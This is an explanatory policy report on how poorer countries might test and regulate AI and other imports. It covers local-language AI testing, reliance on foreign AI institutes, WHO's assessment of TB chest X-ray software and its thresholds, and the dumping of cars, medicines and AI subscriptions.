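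Adapting tests takes more work. Testers in India wanted to use an American test of social bias called BBQ, which covers race, religion and disability but not caste. They first went through its questions by hand, removing some and writing others. Other people then checked that the questions made sense in India. Before testing a model, the team also machine-translated the questions into seven Indian languages, had human translators check the translations, and devised new ways of scoring the answers. India has 22 official languages, so most were still left out.

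Staff are even scarcer. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, draw on their years as civil servants in Bangladesh, whose new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies. They expect one of these, a data authority, to start with about a dozen officials borrowed from the information technology ministry, most of whom know nothing about machine learning. By comparison, the EU's AI Office has around 140 staff and shares the work with national authorities in its member states.

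Other countries have announced AI bodies but not set them up. Ghana launched its AI strategy in October 2023, but by April 2026 it had not set up the Responsible AI Office that the strategy promised. Rwanda had not opened its own either. Its AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, and in 2023, the year the cabinet approved it, the government had raised $1.2 million, or less than 2%. Indonesia had still not set up the ethics council it planned in 2020.

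Rwanda is an especially useful comparison because its medicines regulator rose two levels over much the same period, so a general lack of competence in government is a poor explanation for its falling behind on AI. The medicines regulator had a detailed list of what to fix, a grade to aim for and donors who had agreed to pay. No comparable scheme seems to exist for AI regulators. Rwanda's AI office may also need more time. Rich countries have fallen behind too, and only eight of the EU's 27 members had formally named their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline.

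A government could leave testing to private certification bodies, which already inspect factories and laboratories in many countries. But one of Dias's interviewees said that many of these bodies lack the money and staff to take on AI and do not yet understand the main standard, ISO/IEC 42001. This is one person's account, but it is plausible because the standard is so new.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification would also leave open whether the product itself is safe. The standard sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, such as through policies and procedures for handling risk. An auditor could certify a company that does all this well and still sells a chatbot that gives wrong doses in Bengali. When WHO assesses a generic, it inspects the factory and also requires evidence about the pill. Dias suggests that countries that cannot test products might start by checking companies' practices.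 That would be better than nothing, provided nobody presents the certificate as proof that the product is safe.

### Could they rely on foreign tests?

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, publish some of their results free of charge, including the GLM-5.2 assessment. The British institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and Singapore offers a similar tool called Moonshot.

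The two institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten members in July 2026 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya is the only low- or middle-income country among them. India and China have their own AI safety bodies but are not members.

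The network has published a guide to running tests and comparing their results. This helps a small regulator judge the quality of a foreign evaluation, but it does much less than collaborative registration, in which WHO assesses a product for the countries that will use it and sends them the file. AISI describes the network as a place for institutes to improve their methods, with no procedure for certifying a model or passing a full test report to a country such as Uganda.

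Its members also choose tests according to their own priorities. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, states that CAISI will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". An American agency will naturally look first at biological weapons and cyberattacks on American companies, and is unlikely to test pesticide advice for Ugandan farmers. Dias adds that people who test AI work mostly in English.

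Secrecy is another difficulty. Canada's institute argues, in a paper that AISI summarises, that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. A regulator abroad would therefore see the conclusion without all the evidence. WHO solved a similar problem by letting named officials read confidential reports. AI institutes could do the same, but a leak would do more harm, because a stolen list of working attacks could help anyone who wants to misuse the model, while a stolen medicine dossier mainly hurts the company.

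Confirming that two products are the same is sometimes easier with AI than with medicines. An open-weight model is a set of files, and a computer can check in minutes whether two copies are identical. A regulator could do this for an unmodified copy of Qwen without visiting a factory. A derivative such as Sunflower would correctly fail the check because it is a different model. The regulator could not run the check on a hosted model and would have to trust the provider's word about which version is running.

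Reliance on foreign testing could therefore work for AI when the model is unmodified, the danger does not depend on the country, and the tester publishes enough detail. The receiving country would also need an official who can understand the report and has the authority to act on it. Even with WHO preparing the file and training the people who receive it, only a fraction of participating countries have completed a registration.

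### Which tests have to be local

| What the test measures | Who can do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks | A foreign institute | The model knows the same things wherever it runs |
| Resistance to hijacking, cheating by agents | A foreign institute, with a local check of the finished service | The deployer may add tools or remove filters |
| Refusals in a local language | Speakers of that language, in any country | English results may not carry over |
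| Medical, legal or farming advice | Local professionals | Medicines, laws and crops differ |
| Bias and abuse | Local people | Outsiders may not recognise caste insults or coded words |

Foreign and local institutes could share the work of testing whether models refuse harmful requests. A model that fails to refuse them in Bengali is a risk outside Bangladesh and India too, because an attacker anywhere can translate a request into Bengali and the answer back. American and British institutes therefore have their own reason to test more languages. They would still need Bengali speakers to tell a refusal from a garbled answer, and a Bangladeshi institute could provide those speakers in return for the full results.

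The case for local testing is clearest for AI that gives advice. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore's government paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers. Dias reports that the pilot showed how much a good test depends on the use, since AI in a clinic must make far fewer errors than a customer service chatbot.

Such tests need little computing but a lot of skilled people's time. Suppose a ministry puts 1,000 medical questions in Swahili to a symptom checker and has two clinicians spend five minutes each on every answer. At 500 tokens an answer and $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $12.50. Judging them would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one clinician's time. Most health ministries could afford to do this once, but not in ten languages after every update.

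A paper from France's AI institute on testing with limited resources sensibly recommends deciding first what the result will be used for, then running a light test and going deeper only if something looks wrong. The ministry could start with 100 questions about the mistakes most likely to kill someone, such as children's doses and danger signs in pregnancy. If the system got several wrong, the ministry could reject it after less than 17 hours of clinicians' time. A good result would justify the longer test, because 100 questions can easily miss a rare but fatal error.

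Chowdhury and Das recommend that governments set up one well-funded regulator instead of several, train civil servants before deploying AI, and begin with two or three sectors. For a country with a dozen officials to regulate AI, health is an obvious sector to start with. Its medicines regulator already has staff who can read clinical evidence, and some medicines regulators also oversee medical devices.

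Countries that share a language could share the cost of testing. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda all belong to the East African Community, and could test a Swahili health chatbot together, using the Community's joint medicine reviews as a model. Each government could then make its own decision from the same report, after checking local details such as which medicines its clinics stock. The cost of a Luganda test would be harder to share because nearly all Luganda speakers live in Uganda, which would probably have to pay for the test itself or find a donor.

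## How does WHO assess AI software that reads chest X-rays?

WHO has begun to apply its method for medicines to one kind of AI, software that looks for signs of tuberculosis (TB) in chest X-rays. It approved six products in June 2025 after an independent test and opened a prequalification pilot in 2026, but it does not appear to have prequalified any of the six yet. This software is unusually easy to assess because it does one job and a laboratory test can show whether it was right.

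### What the software does

Roughly half of people with active TB have no symptoms they would report to a nurse, so health programmes use X-rays to find them. Someone has to read those X-rays, and 59% of the TB programmes and aid organisations surveyed in 22 badly affected countries worried about a shortage of radiologists, according to *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021).

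The software gives each X-ray a score, often from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a stronger suspicion of TB. The programme chooses a threshold, and anyone who scores above it gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test, which determines whether they need treatment. At Hamisi Sub-County Hospital in western Kenya, a portable X-ray machine with such software picks out possible cases within minutes, according to PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays*.

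### From a recommendation to a list

WHO (2021) first recommended that programmes could use this kind of software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the evidence as low-certainty. The evidence covered the three products that then had a CE mark, the European sign that a product meets EU rules. Software can score well on X-rays it has already learned from, and according to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, it was essential that developers had no access to the X-rays in these tests.

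A health ministry still had to work out for itself whether a fourth brand was as good as the first three. By 2024 the three makers had released new versions and many competitors had appeared. WHO invited companies to submit their software for testing by FIND, a non-profit in Geneva. FIND's test X-rays come mostly from low- and middle-income countries and are linked to each person's laboratory and clinical results, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026). FIND reported separately on screening in the community, where most people feel well, and in health facilities.

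A WHO advisory group considered the results in January 2025, and WHO announced in June that six products had met its standards. The announcement, reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), does not say how many products were submitted, so it doesn't show how hard the test was to pass.

The earlier study by Codlin and colleagues suggests that such a test is needed. They ran X-rays from Vietnam through 12 products and compared the results with two doctors' readings. Five products were clearly worse than the less experienced doctor, and one did no better than chance. It was version 0.1 and may have been a prototype, but a ministry without its own testers could not have told it from the others.

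Prequalification is a further step, and a company can apply only if its software is meant to replace a human reader and WHO's disease experts have already endorsed it, according to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*. This probably limits the pilot to the six approved products until WHO endorses more. The page lists no TB software that has passed. WHO announced the expansion of its prequalification programme on 25 September 2026, and Europa Press' *La OMS amplía su programa de precalificación de dispositivos médicos con anticonceptivos* (2026) reports that it also covers condoms and contraceptive coils.

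WHO (2022) was looking for a contractor to write the technical requirements in July 2022, four years before the announcement. It now moves faster with laboratory tests for TB. Its *Public announcement to TB in vitro diagnostics manufacturers* gives newly recommended products two years to become prequalified. If WHO applied the same rule to software, the six products would have until June 2027.

### How accurate does the software have to be?

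Testers measure accuracy by sensitivity, the share of people with TB whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without TB whom it clears. In its 2025 announcement, WHO mentioned performance standards but gave no figures. Researchers often use WHO's older minimum target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for this kind of test.

None of the 12 products in the Vietnamese study would have met that target. The best had a specificity of only 66% at a sensitivity of 82%, and flagging more people to reach 90% sensitivity could only have lowered its specificity. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) reported that some of the same brands did better on X-rays from 774 South Africans. Given X-rays from one person with TB and one without, Lunit's software gave the person with TB the higher score about 90% of the time in South Africa and 82% in Vietnam. The patients and X-ray machines differed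 between the two studies, and the software versions may have too.

Whether software reaches a fixed percentage therefore depends partly on how hard the X-rays are to read. WHO's draft requirements address this by requiring companies to compare their software with at least three trained radiologists reading the same people's X-rays. But the result depends on who the radiologists are. In Vietnam, the expert missed 6 of 133 people with TB and the less experienced doctor missed 24. The draft requires companies to report the readers' training and years of experience, which helps WHO notice when software has been compared with poorly trained or inexperienced readers.

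### What the draft requirements cover

WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software* (2024) gives the fullest public account of these requirements. There does not seem to be a public final version, so the pilot may differ from this account in places.

The company has to name the exact version of its algorithm and its release date, which serves the same purpose as naming the factory that makes a medicine. The version it tested should match the version it sells, and the company must justify any difference. If a study used an older version, the company lists what has changed since and explains why the results still hold.

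The company also needs a procedure for controlling changes, including changes to the data it uses to train and test the software. WHO recommends that the company consider draft American guidance on planning changes in advance.

WHO requires evidence that suits the countries where the product will be used. Test X-rays must come from at least two of WHO's six regions, and companies should consider groups such as people with HIV, people who have had TB and people who are badly underweight. WHO also asks companies to consider at least one field study with the local staff who would use the software. The software must detect X-rays that are too poor in quality to read, and if it works both online and offline, the company must test it both ways.

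WHO recommends more than 3,100 people for a study of patients with suspected TB, assuming that 10% have it, and more than 15,350 for a study of general screening, assuming 2%. Both would include about 310 people with TB. The screening study needs more people because TB is rarer in that group, and it must include enough people with TB to measure how many the software misses. A company can also use stored X-rays from at least 760 people with confirmed TB and more than 1,500 without.

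WHO checks compliance through later audits and removes products that fail. Removal would hurt a company only if buyers cared about WHO's list, as they do with HIV medicines. The likely buyers include countries with Global Fund grants, and the Global Fund's *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025) named the products those grants could pay for. The Global Drug Facility, another likely buyer, began choosing suppliers of TB software in July 2026, and companies have until 31 December to apply, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). But the Global Fund's list predates the pilot. If the Global Fund keeps accepting software that WHO has not prequalified, companies will have less reason to apply to WHO.

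Prequalification would not show whether patients benefit, a question WHO leaves to separate studies. A clinic could use excellent software and still run out of sputum tests or lose touch with patients before they start treatment.

### Choosing the threshold

Even accurate software has to be set up well. In the Vietnamese study, 133 of the 1,032 participants had TB according to the sputum test. The researchers tried two thresholds for qXR, software made by the Indian company Qure.ai. They chose the lower one to find as many cases as the expert did and the higher one to match the less experienced doctor.

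| | Threshold 44.1 | Threshold 76.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People with TB found | 127 | 109 |
| People with TB missed | 6 | 24 |
| False alarms | 461 | 307 |
| Sputum tests needed | 588 | 416 |

Raising the threshold saves 172 sputum tests but misses 18 more people with TB, who may infect others. The lower threshold therefore requires about ten extra tests for each extra patient it finds. Most TB programmes would probably accept that if they had enough tests. A programme with only 420 tests would have to use the higher threshold or screen fewer people.

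Finding each extra patient takes more tests where TB is rarer. Suppose a second country screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have TB, and the software is as accurate as it was in Vietnam. The lower threshold would detect 191 of them and require about 5,200 sputum tests, while the higher one would detect 164 and require about 3,500. Each extra patient would take about 63 more tests to find, compared with ten in Vietnam, so the threshold that suited Vietnam might use up this country's supplies in a few months.

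### Why a threshold from one country can fail in another

In practice the software will not be exactly as accurate in the second country. People who have had TB often have scars on their lungs that look like active disease. In the Vietnamese study, when qXR scored one person with TB and one without, it gave the person with TB the higher score 86% of the time among people with no history of TB, but only 73% of the time among people who had had it before. Another product did worse on images from one of the study's two X-ray machines. The study also included only two people with HIV, whose X-rays can look unusual, so it provides almost no evidence of how well the software works for them. In the South African comparison, 18% of participants had HIV.

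Different products do not score X-rays on a common scale. To match the expert's sensitivity in Vietnam, Lunit's software needed a threshold of 3.0 and JF Healthcare's needed 83.4. A clinic that changed supplier but kept its old threshold could miss most patients with tuberculosis or send nearly everyone for a test. Updating a product can cause a milder version of this problem. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology* found that versions 6 and 7 of this widely used product needed notably different thresholds for the same accuracy.

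*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a screening project in the Tondo district of Manila whose staff adjusted the threshold as they went. They began with a threshold of 25 on version 7 of CAD4TB, expecting it to refer 35% of people for a sputum test, the same share as their radiologists had referred. After two weeks it was referring 37.5%, so they raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it to 32, and referrals fell below 25%. In Vietnam, a threshold of 46.7 on the same version had flagged 60% of people, partly because TB was much more common among them.

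The share of people in Manila found to have TB also fell after the last change, from 4.9% of those screened to 4.2%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the higher threshold missed about seven patients in every 1,000 people screened. The project could not count them directly, because it gave sputum tests only to people above the threshold. Any programme that judges its software by the cases the software finds has the same weakness.

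WHO recommends a short local study before a programme chooses a threshold, and *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* advises repeating it after a substantial software update. But a small study may include too few TB patients to measure sensitivity reliably. If 2% of people have TB, a study of 1,000 would include about 20 patients. Software with 95% sensitivity would typically find 19 of them and software with 80% would find 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neighbouring countries with similar patients and X-ray machines could get a clearer answer by pooling their results.

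### Which other AI products could WHO assess this way?

WHO could assess TB software because it does one task with a known right answer, testers can keep a set of X-rays secret, and a few large organisations buy the software for many countries. It also helps that a false alarm leads to a sputum test rather than straight to months of treatment.

| | One task | Known right answer | Secret test set | Large buyer |
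|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB X-ray software | Yes | Yes, from a sputum test | Yes | Yes |
| General chatbot | No | For some questions | Hard to keep secret | Rarely |
| Crop disease from a photo | Yes | Yes, from a laboratory | Yes | Sometimes |
| Credit scoring | Yes | Only for people who got a loan | Yes, from old loans | Rarely |
| Maternal health messages | Partly | For danger signs | Yes | Often |

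A general-purpose chatbot is the least suited to this approach. People may ask it about a fever, a land dispute or a school essay, and no sample of questions represents all its uses as well as a set of X-rays represents TB screening. Many questions also have several good answers and many more bad ones. The test questions are harder to keep secret, because a hosted chatbot's provider receives every question the tester sends. Most people choose a chatbot for themselves, so no large buyer can insist on a certificate.

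Broader medical tools can still be certified. Qure.ai announced in September 2026 that Aira, its system for primary care in poorer countries, had received a CE mark in the EU's second-highest risk class for medical devices. Aira keeps records, analyses them and supports clinical decisions, according to the company's press release, *Qure.ai's Clinical Decision Support System Aira Among World's First* (2026). A buyer would also want to know how often each function fails, and in which languages, but cannot learn that from a single mark.

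A crop advice app that identifies a disease from a photo of a cassava leaf is much like TB software, because a laboratory can check the diagnosis by testing the leaf. Advice on when to plant is harder to assess, because a sensible recommendation can still end in a lost harvest if the rains fail. An agriculture ministry or donor that pays for a service offering both could require a test of its diagnoses now and track harvests to judge its planting advice.

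With credit scoring, lenders eventually learn who repaid, but they learn nothing about the people they turned down, just as the project in Manila learned nothing about people below its threshold. A model could wrongly reject every market trader in a town and still look accurate. A tester could correct for this only if lenders approved some applicants at random, which costs them money. Each lender also chooses its own software, so the pressure to pass a test would have to come from a financial regulator.

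Maternal health messaging services often have a large buyer, such as a health ministry or donor. If a service only sends fixed messages, midwives can read all of them before it starts. If it answers questions freely, a ministry could test its most important decision, which is whether to tell a woman to go to a clinic at once. Midwives would write several hundred test messages in the local language, agree on which ones describe a need for urgent care, and keep the messages secret. Like a TB programme, the ministry would have to choose how cautious the service should be, because a more cautious one would miss fewer emergencies but send more healthy women on long journeys. A pass would cover only the decision about urgent care, and the service's other answers would need their own test.

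## Are substandard products dumped on poor countries?

Companies sell poor countries cars and medicines that richer countries would refuse, and several cases are well documented. In other cases, the maker's home country seems to have had no better protection than the importing country. With AI, the best-documented possible case of dumping is free subscriptions in India. These may hurt rival companies but give users a better product than many would have paid for.

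### Three meanings of dumping

In trade law, dumping means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home or, where there is no usable home price, for less than it costs to make. The definition does not depend on whether the product is safe. If the imports injure local producers, World Trade Organization rules let the importing country charge a duty of up to the price difference. Suppose a carmaker sells a model for $10,000 at home and $8,000 in Kenya. If this harmed Kenyan carmakers, Kenya could add a duty of up to $2,000. The duty would raise the price for Kenyan buyers without making the car safer.

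Regulatory dumping means selling a product, or a version of a product, in a weakly regulated country when the law in stricter countries keeps it off the market for safety reasons. Patents rather than safety kept many of PEPFAR's generic HIV medicines out of American pharmacies, so selling them abroad was not regulatory dumping. The definition doesn't depend on price, and the seller may even charge more than at home. The remedy has to change the product, through a safety standard in the importing country or a rule in the exporting one.

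People also use "dumping" to mean passing on used or outdated goods, such as a 15-year-old van. Only some of these goods are dangerous, so the usual remedies are inspections and limits on age or condition.

### New cars and used cars

In early 2020 Global NCAP crashed a new Nissan Hardbody, one of Africa's best-selling pickups, into a used Nissan Navara built in Europe in 2015. The dummies' readings suggested that the Hardbody's driver would probably have died and the Navara's would probably have walked away. The Hardbody had scored zero stars in an earlier test because its body was so unstable that the airbags did not help. It also lacked electronic stability control, which the European Union already required in new vehicles, so Nissan could not have sold it there.

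Nissan responded to the zero-star result by saying that its cars "meet or exceed regulations in all countries in which they are sold", according to SowetanLIVE's *‘Safety of our customers is our top priority’* (2018). That does not rebut the complaint, which was that South Africa's regulations allowed such a car to be sold.

The Hardbody was an old design that Nissan was still building near Pretoria, rather than a European model with the safety equipment taken out. The design dated from 1997 and had been off sale in Europe for more than ten years, according to Motoring Research's *Crash test highlights vehicle safety ‘double standard‘*. A law requiring airbags would have fixed the Volkswagen Polo tested in India but not the Hardbody, so South Africa needed a crash test.

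The trade in used cars is far larger. Between 2015 and 2018, exporters shipped 14 million used cars, vans and minibuses worldwide, about 80% of them to low- and middle-income countries. Many were of poor quality, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report summarised in Auto Recycling World's *New UN report details the environmental impacts of export of used vehicles*. The totals are rough because importing and exporting countries report very different numbers.

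According to Baskin (2026), *Safer and Cleaner Used Vehicle Programme*, UNEP rated importing countries' used-vehicle rules in 2023 and found them good or very good in 71 countries and weak or very weak in 57. Brunei admits only cars registered within the last three years. Bhutan bans most used cars but accepts electric ones under three years old with less than 30,000 km of travel. Vietnam relies more on emission standards, and Sri Lanka combines an age limit with taxes on large engines and high emissions.

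A car's age is a poor guide to its safety when the new cars on sale are unsafe. Brunei's age limit would have excluded the used Navara and admitted the new Hardbody, so an age limit makes more sense in a country that also requires new cars to meet a crash standard. Emission limits don't ensure safety either. Cars that meet the Euro 4 exhaust standard emit up to 80–90% less pollution than older ones, but an exhaust test won't detect whether someone removed the airbags before shipping the car.

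UNEP wants exporting countries to inspect used vehicles before they leave and to stop the export of any that have reached the end of their life. This could be efficient where a few countries supply most of the vehicles. Japan supplied 85% of Asia-Pacific's used-vehicle imports in 2022, so Japanese inspectors could check most of these vehicles before they reached dozens of smaller ports.

### Did Indian companies send worse medicines to Africa?

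The best-known attempt to find out whether drug companies vary quality by destination is *Poor Quality Drugs and Global Trade*, a 2014 working paper by Bate, Jin, Mathur and Attaran. The researchers collected 1,470 samples of two antibiotics and two tuberculosis medicines from pharmacies in 18 countries. The labels named 17 Indian companies as the makers. Edney, reporting for Bloomberg, gave these shares of substandard samples, meaning those with less than 80% of the stated active ingredient:

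| Medicine | Africa | India | Other middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifampicin, for tuberculosis | 17.5% | 7.8% | Not collected |
| Ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic | Almost 9% | 3.3% | None |

The researchers counted pills with no active ingredient separately, as probable counterfeits. Bate concluded that legal manufacturers were deciding where to send their worst products. The paper's proposed motive was that a company selling weak pills in Africa ran little risk of getting caught.

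India's government and drug industry called the paper part of a smear campaign. CPHI Online's *Indian Industry Decries Smear Campaign Against its Pharma Exporters* details their objections, including that the researchers had neither asked the companies whether the samples were genuine nor recorded how shops had stored them. They also complained that the researchers used the portable Minilab kit and collected only ciprofloxacin outside Africa and India.

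The complaint about the Minilab is the weakest of these. The kit tends to miss bad medicines, which would make every country look better than it was but would not by itself make Africa look worse than India. Counterfeits and poor storage are harder to rule out. A counterfeiter can put an Indian company's name on a weak tablet, and a good tablet can deteriorate in a hot warehouse. Either could produce the gap in the table even if the companies had shipped identical pills everywhere. Bate acknowledged other possible causes in Outsourcing-Pharma's *India accuses American Enterprise Institute researchers of "smear campaign"* (2014), but thought there was little statistical doubt that India's exports to Africa were worse.

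Indian law requires manufacturers to keep samples of the medicines they make, and these could have helped to settle the argument. If a pill bought in an African pharmacy was weak, a weak factory sample from the same batch would have shown that the company was at fault, while a sound one would have shown that the pill had deteriorated or was a fake. But the paper did not name the companies, and it appeared about two years after the last purchase. By then, the exporters' association said, most of the medicines would have expired.

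Opioid exports are a clearer case of regulatory dumping. A BBC investigation found that Aveo, a Mumbai company, was exporting tablets that combined tapentadol, a strong opioid, with carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant, to Ghana, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire. India's health ministry said the country had approved each drug but not the combination (The Week, 2025). Ghana had not approved the tablets either, and nobody had applied to import them, according to Ghana FDA's *FDA Responds to BBC Africa Eye Investigation* (2025). The tablets were unlawful as designed, so counterfeiting and bad storage cannot explain this trade.

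India responded by withdrawing permission to make and export the combination, and officials raided the factory and seized its stock, according to the BBC's *India bans two opioids behind crisis in West Africa*. But most of the trade had always been in tapentadol alone. An AFP investigation published in Dawn found that millions of dollars' worth of high-strength tablets were still leaving India for West Africa every month. Newslaundry's *Opioids without oversight* (2026) also traced shipments to countries that do not approve tapentadol.

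### Poisoned syrup in The Gambia and India

Children's syrups need a liquid to carry the medicine, usually glycerin or propylene glycol. Some manufacturers have substituted diethylene glycol, a cheaper chemical that is used in antifreeze and brake fluid and destroys the kidneys. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* reports at least 15 major outbreaks since 1937, when a contaminated medicine killed 107 people in the United States.

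On 21 June 2022, a shipment of syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals arrived in The Gambia. Five weeks later, a kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital alerted the health ministry to an unusual number of small children with kidney failure. In September the ministry told parents to stop using two kinds of syrup. Laboratory tests then found diethylene glycol and a related poison in four of Maiden's products, and on 4 October, 15 weeks after the shipment arrived, the ministry suspended all imports from the company. Officials and aid workers went from house to house collecting the bottles (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023, *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*).

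By that time 82 children had fallen ill and 66 had died. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) compared 63 of the sick children with 258 healthy ones from the same areas. About 59% of the sick children had taken one of the suspect syrups, compared with 6% of the healthy ones. The 59% may be too low, because many parents could not remember which medicines they had given. About three quarters of the affected families had high incomes by Gambian standards, with piped water and a refrigerator. They could afford medicine, but the Gambia did not detect the poison at its border.

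Bastani and colleagues call this one of the first documented outbreaks of its kind from imported medicine and note that exported medicines may face weaker checks than those for domestic use. But there seems to be no published evidence that Maiden made a safer syrup for Indians.

In 2025 the same poison killed children in India. Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026) reports 26 deaths linked to Coldrif, a cough syrup made by Sresan Pharmaceutical. RAPS's *WHO raises alert over DEG contaminated cough syrup* reports that WHO's October 2025 alert named two more contaminated syrups from other Indian companies. India's regulator said none of the three had been exported, according to The South First's *WHO sounds alarm on toxic Indian cough syrups*. India began requiring laboratory tests on cough syrup before export after the earlier deaths overseas,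 so in this respect foreign children had more protection than Indian children.

Weak control of drug manufacturing explains these deaths better than a plan to send bad medicine abroad. India has about 10,500 drug manufacturing units, most of them small, according to the Pulitzer Center. Large companies buy medicines from small and often poorly equipped firms, both for sale in India and for export to lightly regulated countries, so people in an Indian village and a Gambian town may depend on the same kind of factory. Even within India, shops in villages with fewer than 1,000 residents could sell syrups under looser rules until the government ended the exemption, according to Outlook India's *Govt Ends Special Exemption For Cough Syrups. What It Means*.

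Weak quality control does not rule out deliberate dumping. A company that never tests its solvent endangers customers everywhere, but it may still choose to sell most where it is least likely to get caught. Punishing such companies at home would deter both carelessness and dumping. In *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability*, Goyal and Raju (2026) examined Maiden and two other Indian companies linked to child deaths in India, The Gambia and Uzbekistan, and found that none had faced consequences in India. The authorities have at least brought criminal cases over Coldrif. According to Pahwa (2026), in *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths*, the accused include a doctor who allegedly kept prescribing the syrup and the owner of a firm that supplied diethylene glycol, whom a court released on bail in July 2026.

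### Is anyone dumping AI?

An open-weight model is the same file in Nairobi and New York, so its developer cannot give African users a less safe version, the way a carmaker can leave airbags out of cars sold there. A deployer can run the model without filters, but that deployer may well be a local company. The provider of a hosted model could more easily apply a double standard by quietly giving users in one country a weaker model or looser filters. No published test seems to have found a provider doing this. Testers could check by asking the same questions on the same subscription plan from accounts in several countries.

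Weaker protection in local languages is well documented, at least for the open-weight models in the tests described earlier. Offering these models in poor countries is not regulatory dumping in the strict sense, because developers lawfully offer the same models in Europe. The problem is more like oxytocin that leaves the factory in good condition and spoils in a hot clinic. A company that knows its product fails under local conditions and sells it there without a warning deserves some blame, even if it never made an inferior version for those markets.

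Developers also release models without publishing a safety evaluation. An open-weight release usually reaches every country at once, so poor countries are not singled out. A developer would be engaging in regulatory dumping if it kept a model out of Europe because the model could not meet European safety rules, but still offered it in Uganda. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight family from 2025, looks similar because it excludes people and companies based in the European Union. But Americans could use the models too, and the exclusion does not show that the models were unsafe. There seems to be no clear public case of an AI model failing a rich country's safety rules and then going on sale in poorer countries.

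Older and smaller models on free plans are AI's nearest equivalent to used cars. Companies offer free plans in rich countries too, but people with less money are more likely to stay on them. There seem to be no public figures on which models users in Kenya or Bangladesh get. Even with those figures, a regulator would have to test the models. A former flagship may be safer than a new budget model, just as the used Navara was safer than the new Hardbody.

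On 4 November 2025, OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its paid plans. The plan renews at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Google offered customers of Jio, an Indian phone company, 18 free months of its AI Pro plan. Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, puts the value of that offer at 35,100 rupees, or 1,950 a month, and describes India as a key market in the race for the next billion AI users.

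A price of zero is presumably below cost, so these offers resemble dumping in the trade-law sense. But anti-dumping duties apply to goods, and an AI subscription is a service. India would have to use its competition law, which prohibits predatory pricing, in which a dominant company sells below cost to weaken or eliminate competitors. Dominance would be hard to prove while several large companies are competing for the same users. Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* reports that some subscribers who tried to cancel and named Google's Gemini as their alternative were offered a discount of about 75%.

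The offers may still do damage. An Indian start-up cannot easily charge for a chatbot in Hindi or Tamil when larger companies give theirs away, and if it closes, users may lose a product that worked better in their language. There is no good evidence yet on whether this has happened. But a free year of a better model probably makes the user safer. If the offers were banned, people would go back to the ordinary free plan, which would be no safer than before.

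### What exporting countries could do

Importing countries can set their own standards, but the syrup deaths in The Gambia show that a small country may discover a problem late. Exporting countries could act earlier by checking quality before export. India tests cough syrup this way, and UNEP has proposed inspecting used cars. Such checks suit products whose danger is known and can be tested for quickly.

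Export restrictions can also be too narrow, as the continuing tapentadol trade shows. India could stop the export of any medicine that the destination country has not approved. AFP reported that India's regulator promised something similar in 2025, but only for combinations containing tapentadol. A general rule would require Indian officials to track which medicines dozens of other countries have approved, and those countries would have to publish reliable lists.

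A broader duty would require the home state to stop its companies from exporting anything it considers too dangerous to sell at home. This would clearly have covered Aveo's tablets. But the duty depends on the home country's own controls, which failed badly in the case of Coldrif. It would not easily cover the Hardbody, which Nissan built in South Africa. The exporting government also has little incentive to enforce the duty, because the exports support jobs at home while harming people abroad. India banned the opioid combination only after the BBC had exposed the trade.

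For AI, such a duty would fall mainly on the United States and China, where most leading developers are based. Their governments would have to test for dangers that their own citizens may never face, such as a model giving wrong drug doses when it answers in Swahili. Anyone can download an open-weight model once it is published, so a government could stop its export only by stopping its publication everywhere.

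### Cheap supply and protectionism

Strict export rules could also cut off products that poor countries need. Indian generics helped lower the yearly cost of treating one person for HIV in Africa from about $15,000 in the 1990s to about $200 in 2005, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). With $3 million, a programme could treat 200 people for a year at the first price and 15,000 at the second. An export rule that delayed good generics by a year would have caused many deaths. On a much smaller scale, JibuDocs might not exist without a cheap Chinese AI model.

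Accusations of dumping can also benefit competitors. India Med Today's *Indian Pharma Under Scrutiny* describes a study that linked Indian-made generics to 54% more severe adverse events than American-made ones. Industry experts replied that the study oversimplified the matter and might serve an agenda to undermine India's position in the world market. Rival manufacturers gain from bad news about Indian medicines, but the news may still be true. A regulator can limit the influence of such motives by applying the same test to every supplier, including local ones.

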